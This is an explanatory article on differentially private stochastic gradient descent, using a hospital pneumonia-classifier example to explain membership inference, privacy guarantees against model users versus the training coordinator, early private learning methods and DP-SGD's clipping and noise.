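# Differentially private stochastic gradient descent for deep networks, and how it differs from privacy against a curious coordinator

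## Who could learn about the training data

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network on sensitive records while limiting what anyone who later holds the network can learn about a single record. At each training step, it caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. Most later work builds on the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which protects against an adversary who knows the full training procedure and has the network's parameters. It does not protect the records from the party that runs the training, which sees all of them in the standard setting. Keeping the data from that party requires other tools, mainly cryptographic protocols and secure hardware.

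Suppose five hospitals want a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. None has enough images of its own, so they pool the records of 100,000 patients and hire a company to train a neural network. Once it works, clinics elsewhere pay to send it their own images. One of the 100,000 patients, Anna, had three X-rays at one of the hospitals.

### Three parties and their views

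The hospitals are the data owners. The company is the coordinator, which runs the training and builds the model. The clinics are model users. They took no part in training, and they query the finished network or hold a copy of its parameters. A party's view is everything it observes, and the coordinator's view depends on how the training works.

The company trains by minibatch stochastic gradient descent. The network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, often millions of them. A loss L(θ, x) measures how badly the network does on example x. At each step the company draws a small random batch B of examples and computes for each one the gradient ∇L(θ, x), a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss on x rises fastest. It averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

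θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L(θ, x), summed over the examples x in B.

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The company repeats this thousands of times, until the loss is acceptably low. Anna's images affect the finished network through the gradients they contribute at the steps that use them.

The hospitals could also use federated learning, in which they keep their records, compute the gradients themselves and send only the gradients. The views then differ as follows.

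| Party | View if the hospitals upload their records | View if they keep the records and send gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital (data owner) | Its own patients' records, and usually the finished model | The same, plus the intermediate models that the company sends back |
| The company (coordinator) | Every record, every training step, the finished model | Each hospital's gradients, every intermediate model, the finished model |
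| A clinic (model user) | Predictions, or the finished parameters | Predictions, or the finished parameters |

In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) list six places where an adversary might gain access: the raw data, the training set, one user's gradients, the intermediate models or aggregated gradients, the final parameters, and the predictions. They argue that the primary defence for the first four can often be to restrict access to very few people. The intended use of the model may itself expose the last two. A hostile clinic is a black-box attacker if it sees only predictions, and a white-box attacker if it can inspect the parameters. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) treats the white-box case as realistic wherever the model runs on a device that the attacker controls.

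### What the finished model gives away

A useful classifier must reveal something about patients. If the pooled data show that a certain shadow on the lung usually means pneumonia, a clinic can apply that to Anna's X-ray, or to the X-ray of someone who never visited the five hospitals. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set this kind of inference aside because it can't be prevented in a model that generalises. They asked what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

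The basic attack is membership inference, in which an attacker with a record and access to the model tries to decide whether the record was in the training data. It works because networks tend to be more confident on their training examples than on new ones. An attacker who has Anna's X-ray sends it to the classifier and looks at how confident the answer is. Shokri and colleagues built shadow models that imitated the target. Because they knew what data the shadow models were trained on, they could train a second classifier to tell the answers for members from those for non-members. They needed access only to the target's prediction interface. On models built from 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was over 70%.

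Averages like these are a poor guide to any one patient's risk. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 networks on random subsets of the patients in each of seven clinical datasets. For every record, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. They measured the difference by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a network trained on the record is more confident about it than a network that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 1 means the two groups of networks can be told apart perfectly. Across all records the attacks did little better than guessing, but they succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients.

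That group grew with the size of the network. In a set of skin images, Knolle and colleagues had to treat each image as a separate patient. The share with an AUC of 0.95 or more rose from none for a small residual network to one in ten for a large pre-trained vision transformer. Unusual patients were the most exposed. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of malignancy were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the data overall, although the networks were trained only to grade breast density.

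A model's diagnostic accuracy does not show how exposed its patients are. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of fixed image encoders for chest radiographs. With one of the encoders, a linear classifier and a small neural network diagnosed about equally well (test AUC of 0.772 and 0.766), but the share of patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.9 was 1.4% for the linear classifier and 59.6% for the neural network. Both groups of researchers score each patient by that patient's most exposed image, which inflates the figures for people with many images. This inflation cannot explain scores as high as 0.9, because when Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, 99% of patients scored below about 0.61.

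A successful attack may do Anna little harm, since having once had a chest X-ray is hardly a damaging secret. Knolle and colleagues contrast such general populations with a model that predicts from blood tests how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in that model's training data has cancer. The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the target beforehand. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about models of health records, and adds that the attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information. In emergency-department data, however, Knolle and colleagues found that some patients stayed highly exposed even to an attacker who knew only basic clinical information such as age, sex, chief complaints and vital signs.

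In an extraction attack, the attacker recovers the training example itself. This is mostly a danger with generative models. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes the usual method, which is to generate text from the target model and pick out passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does, since those are likely to be memorised. Rare and unique sequences are the most exposed, and memorisation can occur without overfitting. An attacker could recover little from a pneumonia classifier that returns a single number, but much more from a language model trained on the same hospitals' clinical notes.

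*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* focuses on membership tests because extraction is difficult to characterise formally and seems intuitively to be the harder task. This choice is sensible because anyone who could extract a person's record from the model would also know that it was in the training data, so limiting membership inference also does much to limit extraction.

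### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is such a limit. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the hospital example, M is the whole training run and its output is the finished network. D contains Anna's record and D′ lacks it. If the inequality holds, the run is nearly as likely to produce any given network without her record as with it. Smaller ε and δ bring these probabilities closer together, which makes privacy stronger.

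If δ is small enough to ignore, Bayes' rule shows how much an attacker's confidence that Anna is in the data can change after seeing the network. The attacker starts with some odds that she is in the data and multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities above, which is at most e^ε. With ε = 1 and a prior of 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, so the attacker can end up at most about 73% sure (and at least 27%). Ted writes in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that "this gets scary quite fast" for larger values. At ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can become 94%. Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning practitioners usually accept ε up to 10, at which a 50% prior can rise above 99.99%. These limits apply to the strongest imaginable attacker, who knows every record except Anna's. Abadi and colleagues even allow the attacker to control the other records. A real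 attacker may learn far less.

The same condition limits the error rates of an attack. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives the constraint e^ε · P(false positive) + P(false negative) ≥ 1 − δ, which also holds with the two error rates swapped. If an attacker wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 and ε = 1 per patient, the attacker can correctly flag at most about 2.7 members in 1,000. Askari and Golnari trained a small neural network without this protection and could correctly flag 124 members in 1,000 at the same false-positive rate.

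Even a small δ can allow a serious leak. A procedure that publishes each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With 100,000 patients and δ = 1/100,000, it exposes one patient's record on average. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. They add that the common mechanisms do not fail this catastrophically, because where the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does.

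The privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record, matters as much as ε. Anna has three X-rays. If the company guarantees ε = 1 per image, the guarantee for all her images together weakens to ε = 3, and the ceiling for an attacker with a 50% prior rises from 73% to 95%. In general, a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. The mammography dataset of Knolle and colleagues has 360,159 images from 19,429 patients, between 18 and 19 each, so ε = 1 per image gives the average patient almost no formal protection. When they trained with per-record DP, the attacks weakened for everyone, but at ε = 1 some patients were still more exposed than the per-record bound would allow. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers single records rather than whole patients. They recommend applying the guarantee per patient.

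Published values of ε also depend on which datasets count as neighbours. Under the definition above, neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record, but some authors instead allow one record to be replaced with any other. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the guarantee under replacement is roughly twice as strong at the same ε, so anyone comparing two values of ε has to check which definition each is based on.

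### Noise, post-processing and composition

The standard way to satisfy the definition is to compute the quantity of interest and add noise in proportion to its sensitivity, the most that one record can change it. Say the hospitals want to publish how many of their patients had pneumonia. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Gaussian mechanism adds a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity. For ε below 1 it is enough to take

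σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives σ ≈ 10.6. A true count of 8,000 might come out as 7,991 or 8,013, which is close enough for most purposes, while the noise hides the difference of one that Anna makes. For a list of numbers, the mechanism adds noise to every entry, and the sensitivity is the greatest Euclidean length of the change. A single odd image can produce an arbitrarily long gradient, so the sensitivity of gradients has no limit. DP-SGD therefore scales long gradients down to a fixed length before it adds the noise.

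Once noise has been added to the gradients, no computation on them can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the records again. Because of this property, called post-processing, adding noise to the gradients is enough to extend the guarantee to the parameters the company computes from them and to the predictions the clinics compute from those parameters.

Repeated use of the same records weakens their privacy. If the company runs two procedures on the pooled data with guarantees ε₁ and ε₂, the guarantee against someone who sees both results is only ε₁ + ε₂, and the δs add up as well. This rule is called composition. Ted gives the short proof for δ = 0. The two procedures draw their noise independently, so the probability of a pair of results is a product of two probabilities, and one record can change these by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂. Applied naively to training, the rule gives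 a very weak guarantee, since 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each would come to ε = 100. Much of the theory behind DP-SGD consists of finding tighter bounds on the total privacy loss over many steps.

### Whose view the guarantee covers

A differential privacy guarantee applies to a particular party's view, because the inequality compares the probabilities of what that party sees. For a clinic, M's output is the finished network, and the noise the company added during training makes the inequality hold. Suppose instead that the output is the company's view, and S is the set of all views that contain Anna's record. S has probability 1 if her record is in the pooled data and 0 if it is not. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which holds only if δ = 1, and that guarantees nothing. More noise would not help, because the company had the record before it added any.

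In central DP, a trusted coordinator collects the raw data and adds the noise itself. In local DP, each data owner randomises its data before anyone else sees them. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, central DP protects only against an adversary who attacks the model. *Differentially-Private "Draw and Discard" Machine Learning* (2018) lists the remaining threats as security breaches, subpoenas and malicious employees at the company that holds the data. Local DP protects against these, because an intruder finds only noisy data, but it typically reduces accuracy a great deal.

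*Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026), a paper on central DP, makes the same exclusion. It assumes a trusted curator and disclaims protection against a compromised curator or exposed training states, and for people who contribute several records. DP-SGD's guarantee is slightly broader because, as Ponomareva and colleagues explain, the usual analysis treats the entire sequence of noisy gradients as the output, so a leaked intermediate model is also covered. The guarantee does not cover anything the company's machines held before they added the noise.

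In federated learning, the hospitals keep their images and the company sees only gradients. Ulukus, Avestimehr and colleagues (2021), in *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning*, warn that gradients may also leak information, and in some cases an attacker can reconstruct images from them (gradient inversion). Cryptography can hide the individual gradients and show the company only their sum (secure aggregation), but Ulukus and colleagues note that even the sum may reveal something about individuals. Neither measure protects against the clinics. Knolle and colleagues point out that their attacks work on the finished model, so keeping the data at the hospitals during training does not prevent them. Protecting against the clinics does not protect against the company either, so a consortium worried about both has to address each separately.

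How much the company can learn also depends on how it behaves. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which can inspect every message it receives but cannot tamper with the training, from a malicious one, which can do both. If the hospitals have uploaded their records, even an honest-but-curious company can read them all. If they send gradients instead, a malicious company can learn more than an honest-but-curious one by altering the network to make the gradients more revealing.

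A malicious company can also leave out the noise and claim to have added it. Anna then loses her protection against the clinics as well, because in central DP that protection depends entirely on the coordinator doing what it promised. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore make the guarantee conditional on the implementation being trusted or verified. Nobody can determine from the finished parameters alone whether noise was added, because training with or without it could have produced the same numbers.

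## The first private gradient methods (2006 to 2015)

For most of the decade after Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006, researchers studied protection from model users separately from protection from the coordinator. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) gave the coordinator the entire dataset and limited what the published classifier revealed. They contrasted this with secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other use cryptography to compute a result from their combined data. Such a protocol hides the inputs during the computation but does not limit what the result reveals.

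### Noise in the finished classifier

Chaudhuri and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. A linear classifier has one weight for each of the d features of a record x, and it predicts yes or no from the sign of the weighted sum f·x. Training finds the weights f that minimise

J(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ f·xᵢ) + (Λ/2) · ‖f‖².

Here n is the number of records, and yᵢ is the correct answer for record i, either +1 or −1. The loss ℓ penalises wrong or uncertain predictions, and the second term penalises large weights. In logistic regression, for example, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Every record has length at most 1, and the slope of ℓ is never steeper than 1.

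Without noise, even this simple model is not differentially private for any ε. Replacing one record can change the weights, so an attacker who knows all the other records could tell with certainty which of two candidate records was in the data.

In output perturbation, the coordinator trains as usual and then adds noise to the weights. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the minimiser, which is the furthest it can move when one record is replaced. J is strongly convex, curving upwards at a rate of at least Λ in every direction, so it has a single minimiser, and its gradient grows by at least Λ for every unit of distance from that point. Each record contributes at most 1/n to the length of the gradient, so replacing one record changes the gradient by at most 2/n and moves the minimiser by at most 2/(nΛ). The coordinator adds a vector with a random direction and an average length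 of 2d/(nΛε), which gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

Suppose the hospitals fit a logistic regression to 100 measurements from each of 100,000 patients, with Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1. One patient can move the weights by at most 0.002, and the noise has an average length of 0.2. The weight vector can have a length of up to about 12, so the classifier may well still be useful. But the average length of the noise grows in proportion to the number of weights, and with a million weights it would be 2,000.

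Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed objective perturbation, in which the coordinator adds the noise before training. It draws a random vector b and minimises J(f) + (1/n) · b·f, which tilts the loss surface in a random direction. The gradient must be zero at the minimum, so for a given dataset exactly one b leads to any particular set of weights. The result is private because replacing a record moves that b a distance of at most 2, and the coordinator draws b from a distribution in which two vectors that close have nearly the same probability. A small correction to ε, about 0.0005 in the hospital example, accounts for the change in the curvature of the loss.

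This second method generally gave more accurate classifiers in their experiments, consistent with their theory. For logistic regression, cutting the excess error by a factor of 100 multiplies the amount of data that privacy requires by about 1,000 under output perturbation and 100 under objective perturbation. They also protected the choice of Λ, since tuning on sensitive records can leak information. Their procedure trains candidate classifiers on separate parts of the data and picks one partly at random, but it needs much more data.

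Neither method carries over to deep networks. The bound of 2/(nΛ) and the one-to-one match between b and the weights both depend on J having a single minimum. The loss of a deep network can have many minima, and removing one X-ray could lead training to a different one. Abadi and colleagues note that there is generally no useful, tight description of how the final parameters depend on the training data. A coordinator could still add enough noise to cover the worst case, but that much noise would make the network useless.

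### Noise in every gradient

In *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (2013), Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate added noise to every gradient update, so they did not need to bound how far one record could move the final parameters. They tested this on logistic regression, where the gradient of the loss on one record has length at most 1. Replacing a record therefore changes the sum of the gradients over a batch by at most 2 at every step, whatever the parameter values.

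They also divided the records into disjoint minibatches and went through them once, so each record directly affects only one noisy gradient. For that record, every later step is post-processing, so the whole run has the same ε as a single step.

With one record per batch, the noise made the results highly variable. Song and her co-authors found that a moderate increase in the batch size recovered much of the lost accuracy. Their method adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the gradients at any batch size, so the noise in the average gradient shrinks as the batch grows. With ten weights and ε = 1, the noise has an average length of 20, while the gradient of a single record has a length of at most 1. Averaging over a batch of 50 reduces the noise to 0.4. Very large batches are also a problem, because a single pass over the data then contains few steps.

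The restriction to disjoint batches turned out to be expensive. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, a paper with the same main title as the one by Chaudhuri and colleagues, showed that training does better if it can return to the same records many times. Their algorithm repeats the following step n² times:

1. Pick one of the n records at random, and compute the gradient of its loss.
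2. Multiply the gradient by n, to estimate the gradient of the loss summed over all records.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate.
4. Move the parameters against the noisy gradient. If they leave a fixed convex region, move them to the nearest point inside it.

With 100,000 records, this means ten billion steps, and the algorithm draws each record about 100,000 times. The privacy loss stays bounded because any given record is probably not used in a given step, so each step adds far less privacy loss than it would with the same noise if the record were always used.

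For a convex loss with p parameters, and with the region and the gradients scaled to size 1, Bassily and colleagues proved that the summed loss ends up within about √p/ε of its minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. Per record, the excess is

√p / (nε).

Keeping this error constant takes 10 times as many records for a model with 100 times as many parameters, and twice as many if ε is halved. The best earlier bound for losses with sharp corners was larger by a factor of √n, or about 316 for 100,000 records. The support vector machine, a common linear classifier, has such a loss, and Chaudhuri and colleagues had to smooth it before they could apply their methods.

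Bassily and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, the summed loss on some dataset exceeds its minimum by at least the order of √p/ε (or n, if that is smaller). Their proof uses a simple loss whose minimiser points in the direction of the sum of the records. An algorithm that found this direction too accurately would also reveal the averages of p yes-or-no attributes more accurately than differential privacy allows. The bound concerns the worst dataset, so a coordinator may do better on real data, but no private algorithm can improve the general guarantee by more than logarithmic factors.

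Allowing a small failure probability δ makes a much lower error possible. With δ = 0, the lowest achievable error is on the order of p/ε, which for a million parameters is 1,000 times √p/ε.

The algorithm's most useful feature for deep learning is that its privacy proof does not require a convex loss, although its accuracy guarantee does. The proof requires only a limit on the length of each record's gradient, which a coordinator can impose on a deep network by clipping the gradients.

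### Noise before collection

All of these methods let the coordinator see every record. Survey researchers had addressed that problem long before differential privacy. In the 1960s Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, in which people randomise their own answers before handing them over. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which each respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* recounts that the computer security pioneers Turn and Ware mentioned the technique decades before Google's RAPPOR system made it commonplace on the Web.

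Suppose the company asks all 100,000 patients in this way whether they have ever smoked. A yes is twice as likely from a smoker as from a non-smoker, so each patient has local differential privacy with ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even against the company. If a fraction r of the patients answer yes, the company estimates the true fraction as 3r − 1. Because the answers are randomised, its estimate of the number of smokers has a standard deviation of about 450. A trusted company that collected the true answers and used the Gaussian mechanism would need to add noise with a standard deviation of only about 8 for the same ε, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

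Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that when individuals randomise their own data, known as the local model, a learner can solve exactly the problems that are solvable with statistical queries, which return the approximate average of some property over the population. Gradient descent fits this pattern, since each step uses an average gradient. Other problems become very hard, such as parity, where the label depends on whether an unknown subset of a record's bits contains an odd number of ones. To learn parity, local algorithms need a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of bits, whereas a trusted coordinator needs only about 1/ε times as many as it would without privacy.

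Parity is an artificial task, but another of their results bears more directly on training. They constructed a problem that local algorithms can solve efficiently over several rounds of questions but that requires exponentially many records if everyone must answer in a single round. Gradient descent normally takes many rounds, because each gradient depends on the parameters that the previous ones produced, so a company that trains this way has to keep going back to the same people instead of collecting their answers once, as a survey can.

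Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, studied how much accuracy ordinary statistical estimation loses when the data stay private "even from the statistician". For ε below 1, local privacy reduces the effective sample size from n to at most ε²n, up to a constant. For many problems with d dimensions, it falls to about ε²n/d. With ε = 0.5, the 100,000 patients give about as much accuracy as 25,000 would without local privacy when estimating a single number, and about as much as 250 would when estimating 100 numbers together. Halving ε requires four times as many records for the same accuracy, compared with twice as many in the central bound of Bassily and colleagues.

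Duchi and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that no locally private method can avoid these losses. They also showed that Warner's randomised response is optimal, up to constant factors, for estimating what proportion of a population falls into each category. Under these bounds, a network with a million parameters would need an enormous number of participants.

### Sharing gradients instead of records

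Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, brought the untrusted coordinator into deep learning. One of their examples was a group of medical institutions that cannot legally pool their records, much like the five hospitals. They considered secure multiparty computation too slow, and its use for deep learning was still an open problem. In their system the participants agree on a network and a task, and a parameter server stores the shared parameters. Each participant then repeats these steps:

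1. Download the latest shared parameters, or only those that participants have updated most often, and overwrite the local copies.
2. Train on the local records for one epoch, meaning one full pass, by ordinary stochastic gradient descent.
3. Subtract the old value of each parameter from the new one. Shokri and Shmatikov call these differences gradients, although each covers a whole epoch.
4. Select a small fraction of them, such as 10%. The participant can take the largest, or a random sample of those above a threshold.
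5. Truncate the selected values to a fixed range from −γ to γ, add noise if desired, and upload them. The server adds them to the shared parameters.

The network still learns if participants don't take turns, train at different speeds and overwrite each other's updates. After training, each participant has its own copy of the network, so a hospital can classify new X-rays without sending them to anyone.

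Shokri and Shmatikov tested the system with 30 to 150 participants, each holding 1% of the training data. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, they report an accuracy of 99.14% when participants share 10% of their parameters and 98.71% when they share 1%. Training on the pooled data gave 99.17%, and a participant training alone reached 93.16%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 93.12% with 10% sharing, 89.86% with 1% sharing, 92.99% with pooled data and 81.82% alone. These results show that institutions can train a model together without sharing their records, but the training used no noise and so had no differential privacy guarantee.

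In the private version, each participant has a privacy budget of ε per epoch and divides it equally among the values it may upload. The participant picks a parameter at random and adds noise to both its gradient and the threshold. If the noisy gradient exceeds the noisy threshold, the participant adds fresh noise to the gradient and uploads it. Otherwise it tries another parameter. This procedure, the sparse vector technique, uses no privacy budget on gradients that fail the test.

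The participants add the noise themselves, so the guarantee holds against the server as well as anyone who later uses the model. Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that everyone is honest-but-curious. They also suggested anonymous uploads, so that a curious server could not link a participant's updates to each other.

The weakness is that they reported ε per parameter, plotting the noisy system's accuracy against per-parameter budgets from 0.001 to 100. Their convolutional network for MNIST has 105,506 parameters, so a participant who shares 10% uploads up to about 10,550 values in each epoch. A budget of 1 per parameter adds up to ε ≈ 10,550 for a single epoch. A tighter composition rule would lower that figure, but it would still be in the thousands. Abadi and colleagues put the total privacy loss per participant on MNIST at more than several thousand. At that level, the guarantee places no meaningful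 limit on what the server or a model user can learn. The noisy system beat training alone when there were many participants and each shared a large fraction of its gradients, but sharing more values also raises the total privacy loss.

Abadi and colleagues also objected that Shokri and Shmatikov based the noise on an estimate of the sensitivity when a hard guarantee was possible. They had expected to do better by limiting the length of the whole gradient, but left this to future work. When a participant truncates each value separately, one record can change all 10,550 values by 2γ, which changes the length of the whole update by about 205γ. Limiting the total length keeps the sensitivity the same however many parameters the network has.

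## DP-SGD: clipping and noise for deep networks (2016)

Abadi and colleagues combined the noisy gradients and random sampling of Bassily's algorithm with clipping, which limits the length of each example's gradient. The privacy guarantee of their algorithm, DP-SGD, therefore does not depend on the shape of the loss.

### One training step

Before training, the coordinator sets the clipping threshold C, the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the learning rate η and the number of steps. It gives the parameters θ random starting values and then repeats the following:

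1. Put each of the n training examples into the batch B with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example x in the batch: g(x) = ∇L(θ, x).
3. Clip each gradient: ḡ(x) = g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖ / C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise: s = Σ ḡ(x) + N(0, σ²C²I). The last term is an independent random draw for every parameter, with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
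5. Divide by the expected batch size: g̃ = s / (qn).
6. Move the parameters against the result: θ ← θ − η · g̃.

At the end, the coordinator releases θ and uses an accountant to compute ε and δ for the whole run. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which gives much smaller totals than earlier composition rules. Step 5 divides by a constant because the actual batch size varies and depends on which records are in the batch, though researchers have since disputed details of this step.

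Take a network with only two parameters and a batch of three X-rays, the first of them Anna's, with C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient | Sum without this example | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's X-ray | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.6) | 1 |
| Second X-ray | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| Third X-ray | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) | (0.9, 1.2) | 1 |

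The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2). Suppose σ = 1 and the noise is (−0.7, 1.1). The noisy sum is then (0.2, 1.3), and dividing by an expected batch size of 3 gives about (0.07, 0.43). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.007, −0.043). The noise dominates here because the batch is tiny. The sum of 600 clipped gradients can have a norm of up to 600, while the noise stays the same size.

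Removing an example takes away its clipped gradient and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum changes by at most C. This bound is the sum's sensitivity, and step 4 is an ordinary use of the Gaussian mechanism. The bound applies to a single example, so if all three X-rays were Anna's, removing her could change the sum by up to 3C.

Gaussian noise suits networks with many parameters because its scale depends on the Euclidean length of the change. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that the scale of Laplace noise, the other standard choice, depends on the sum of the absolute changes. For a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a million parameters, that sum is 1,000.

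### Why clipping comes before averaging

Gradient clipping was already common in deep learning for reasons unrelated to privacy. Abadi and colleagues remark that it usually suffices in that setting to clip the average gradient of the batch. This takes much less computation than clipping each example's gradient, but it is not enough for privacy.

In the example, the average of the unclipped gradients is (1.1, 0.8). Its length is 1.36, so clipping it to length 1 gives (0.81, 0.59). Without Anna's X-ray, and with the same divisor of 3, the average would be (0.1, −0.53), which is shorter than 1, so clipping would not change it. Her X-ray therefore moves the clipped average by 1.33. If the coordinator instead clips each gradient separately before averaging, her X-ray can move the average by at most 0.33.

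The advantage of clipping each gradient separately grows with the batch size. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, note that clipping an aggregate of unbounded gradients limits its sensitivity only to 2C. One enormous gradient can reverse the direction of the clipped average, however many other examples are in the batch. The noise would then have to hide a change of length 2C, although the clipped average is never longer than C. Clipping 600 gradients separately limits the change in their average to C/600, which is 1,200 times smaller.

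### Choosing the clipping threshold

The noise has a standard deviation of σC, so a larger threshold C means more noise for the same privacy. A smaller threshold shortens more of the gradients, which biases their average because the longest gradients lose the most. Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. But that median is computed from the sensitive records, and the formal guarantee, as Gaponov and colleagues state it, requires C to be fixed independently of the data. A coordinator that follows the recommendation therefore has to account for the extra privacy loss or measure the median on public data instead.

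Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, show how bad the bias can be, using a model with one parameter x and three records with values −3, −3 and 9. The loss on a record a is ½(x − a)², so its gradient is x − a, and the average loss is lowest at the mean, x = 1. At that point the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. Clipping them with C = 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training moves x away from the minimum. It settles only at x = −2.5, where two gradients of 0.5 balance the clipped −1 from the third record. Gaponov and colleagues give a similar example, in which the clipped average points in the opposite direction to the true one. They add that a larger batch would not help, because the batch already contains every example.

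*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, clipping keeps DP-SGD from bringing the squared length of the average gradient below the order of min(v, v²/C²), where v is the variance of the examples' gradients around their average and C is the clipping threshold. A smaller learning rate does not lower this floor. Once C² exceeds v, doubling C divides the floor by four but also multiplies the variance of the noise by four.

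DP-SGD often works well in practice even with a small clipping threshold. Chen and colleagues attribute this to symmetry in how the examples' gradients scatter around their average. If the scatter is even, clipping shrinks both sides about equally, and the expected result still points in a useful direction. They projected gradients from private training runs on two image datasets onto random planes, and found that the scatter was lopsided at the start but soon became nearly symmetric. Gaponov and colleagues reach a compatible result without assuming symmetry. They find that clipping mostly rescales the average gradient, with an error that depends on how much the examples' gradients differ. The bias from clipping should therefore matter most late in training, when the average gradient is small but the individual gradients still differ.

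This is reassuring for standard benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence for the hospitals, whose data may include a few unusual patients with long gradients that all point the same way, like the record at 9. For lopsided gradients, Chen and colleagues also propose adding some noise before clipping as well as after. This reduces the bias but makes each step more variable, and the extra noise provides no privacy by itself.

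### Batch size

A larger batch reduces the noise relative to the gradient, but it also uses each example more often, which increases the privacy loss per step. Abadi and colleagues proved a bound in which the total ε grows in proportion to q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps. If the coordinator doubles the batch size and keeps ε and σ fixed, it can take only a quarter as many steps, which is half as many passes over the data.

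On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size was roughly the square root of the number of training examples, or about 245 for 60,000 images. This rule did not hold on CIFAR-10, where it would give about 224 for 50,000 images. Batches of 600 gave poor results, and they had to use 2,000 or more.

Gaponov and colleagues explain why large batches help. Noise across d parameters has a length of about σC√d, which averaging over the batch reduces to σC√d/|B|. They trained a network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. With a batch of 64, the noise in the averaged gradient was 12.9 times as long as C, the maximum length of the averaged clipped gradient. With a batch of 5,000, it was 0.56 times as long as C, although the higher sampling rate had raised the necessary σ from 0.58 to 1.98. The best batch sizes gave a ratio between 0.4 and 0.6. Across their image and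 language experiments, the best batch size was 10 to 100 times as large with privacy as without it.

### The cost of separate gradients

Step 3 needs the gradient of each example, but the usual training software returns only the average gradient for a batch. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) notes that neither PyTorch nor TensorFlow, the two main libraries, naturally supported per-example gradients. A coordinator can process the examples one at a time, but then it loses the parallel computation that makes graphics processors fast. Abadi and colleagues used a method by co-author Ian Goodfellow that computes the gradients of all the examples in a batch together. Their implementation did not cover convolutional layers, which most image networks use.

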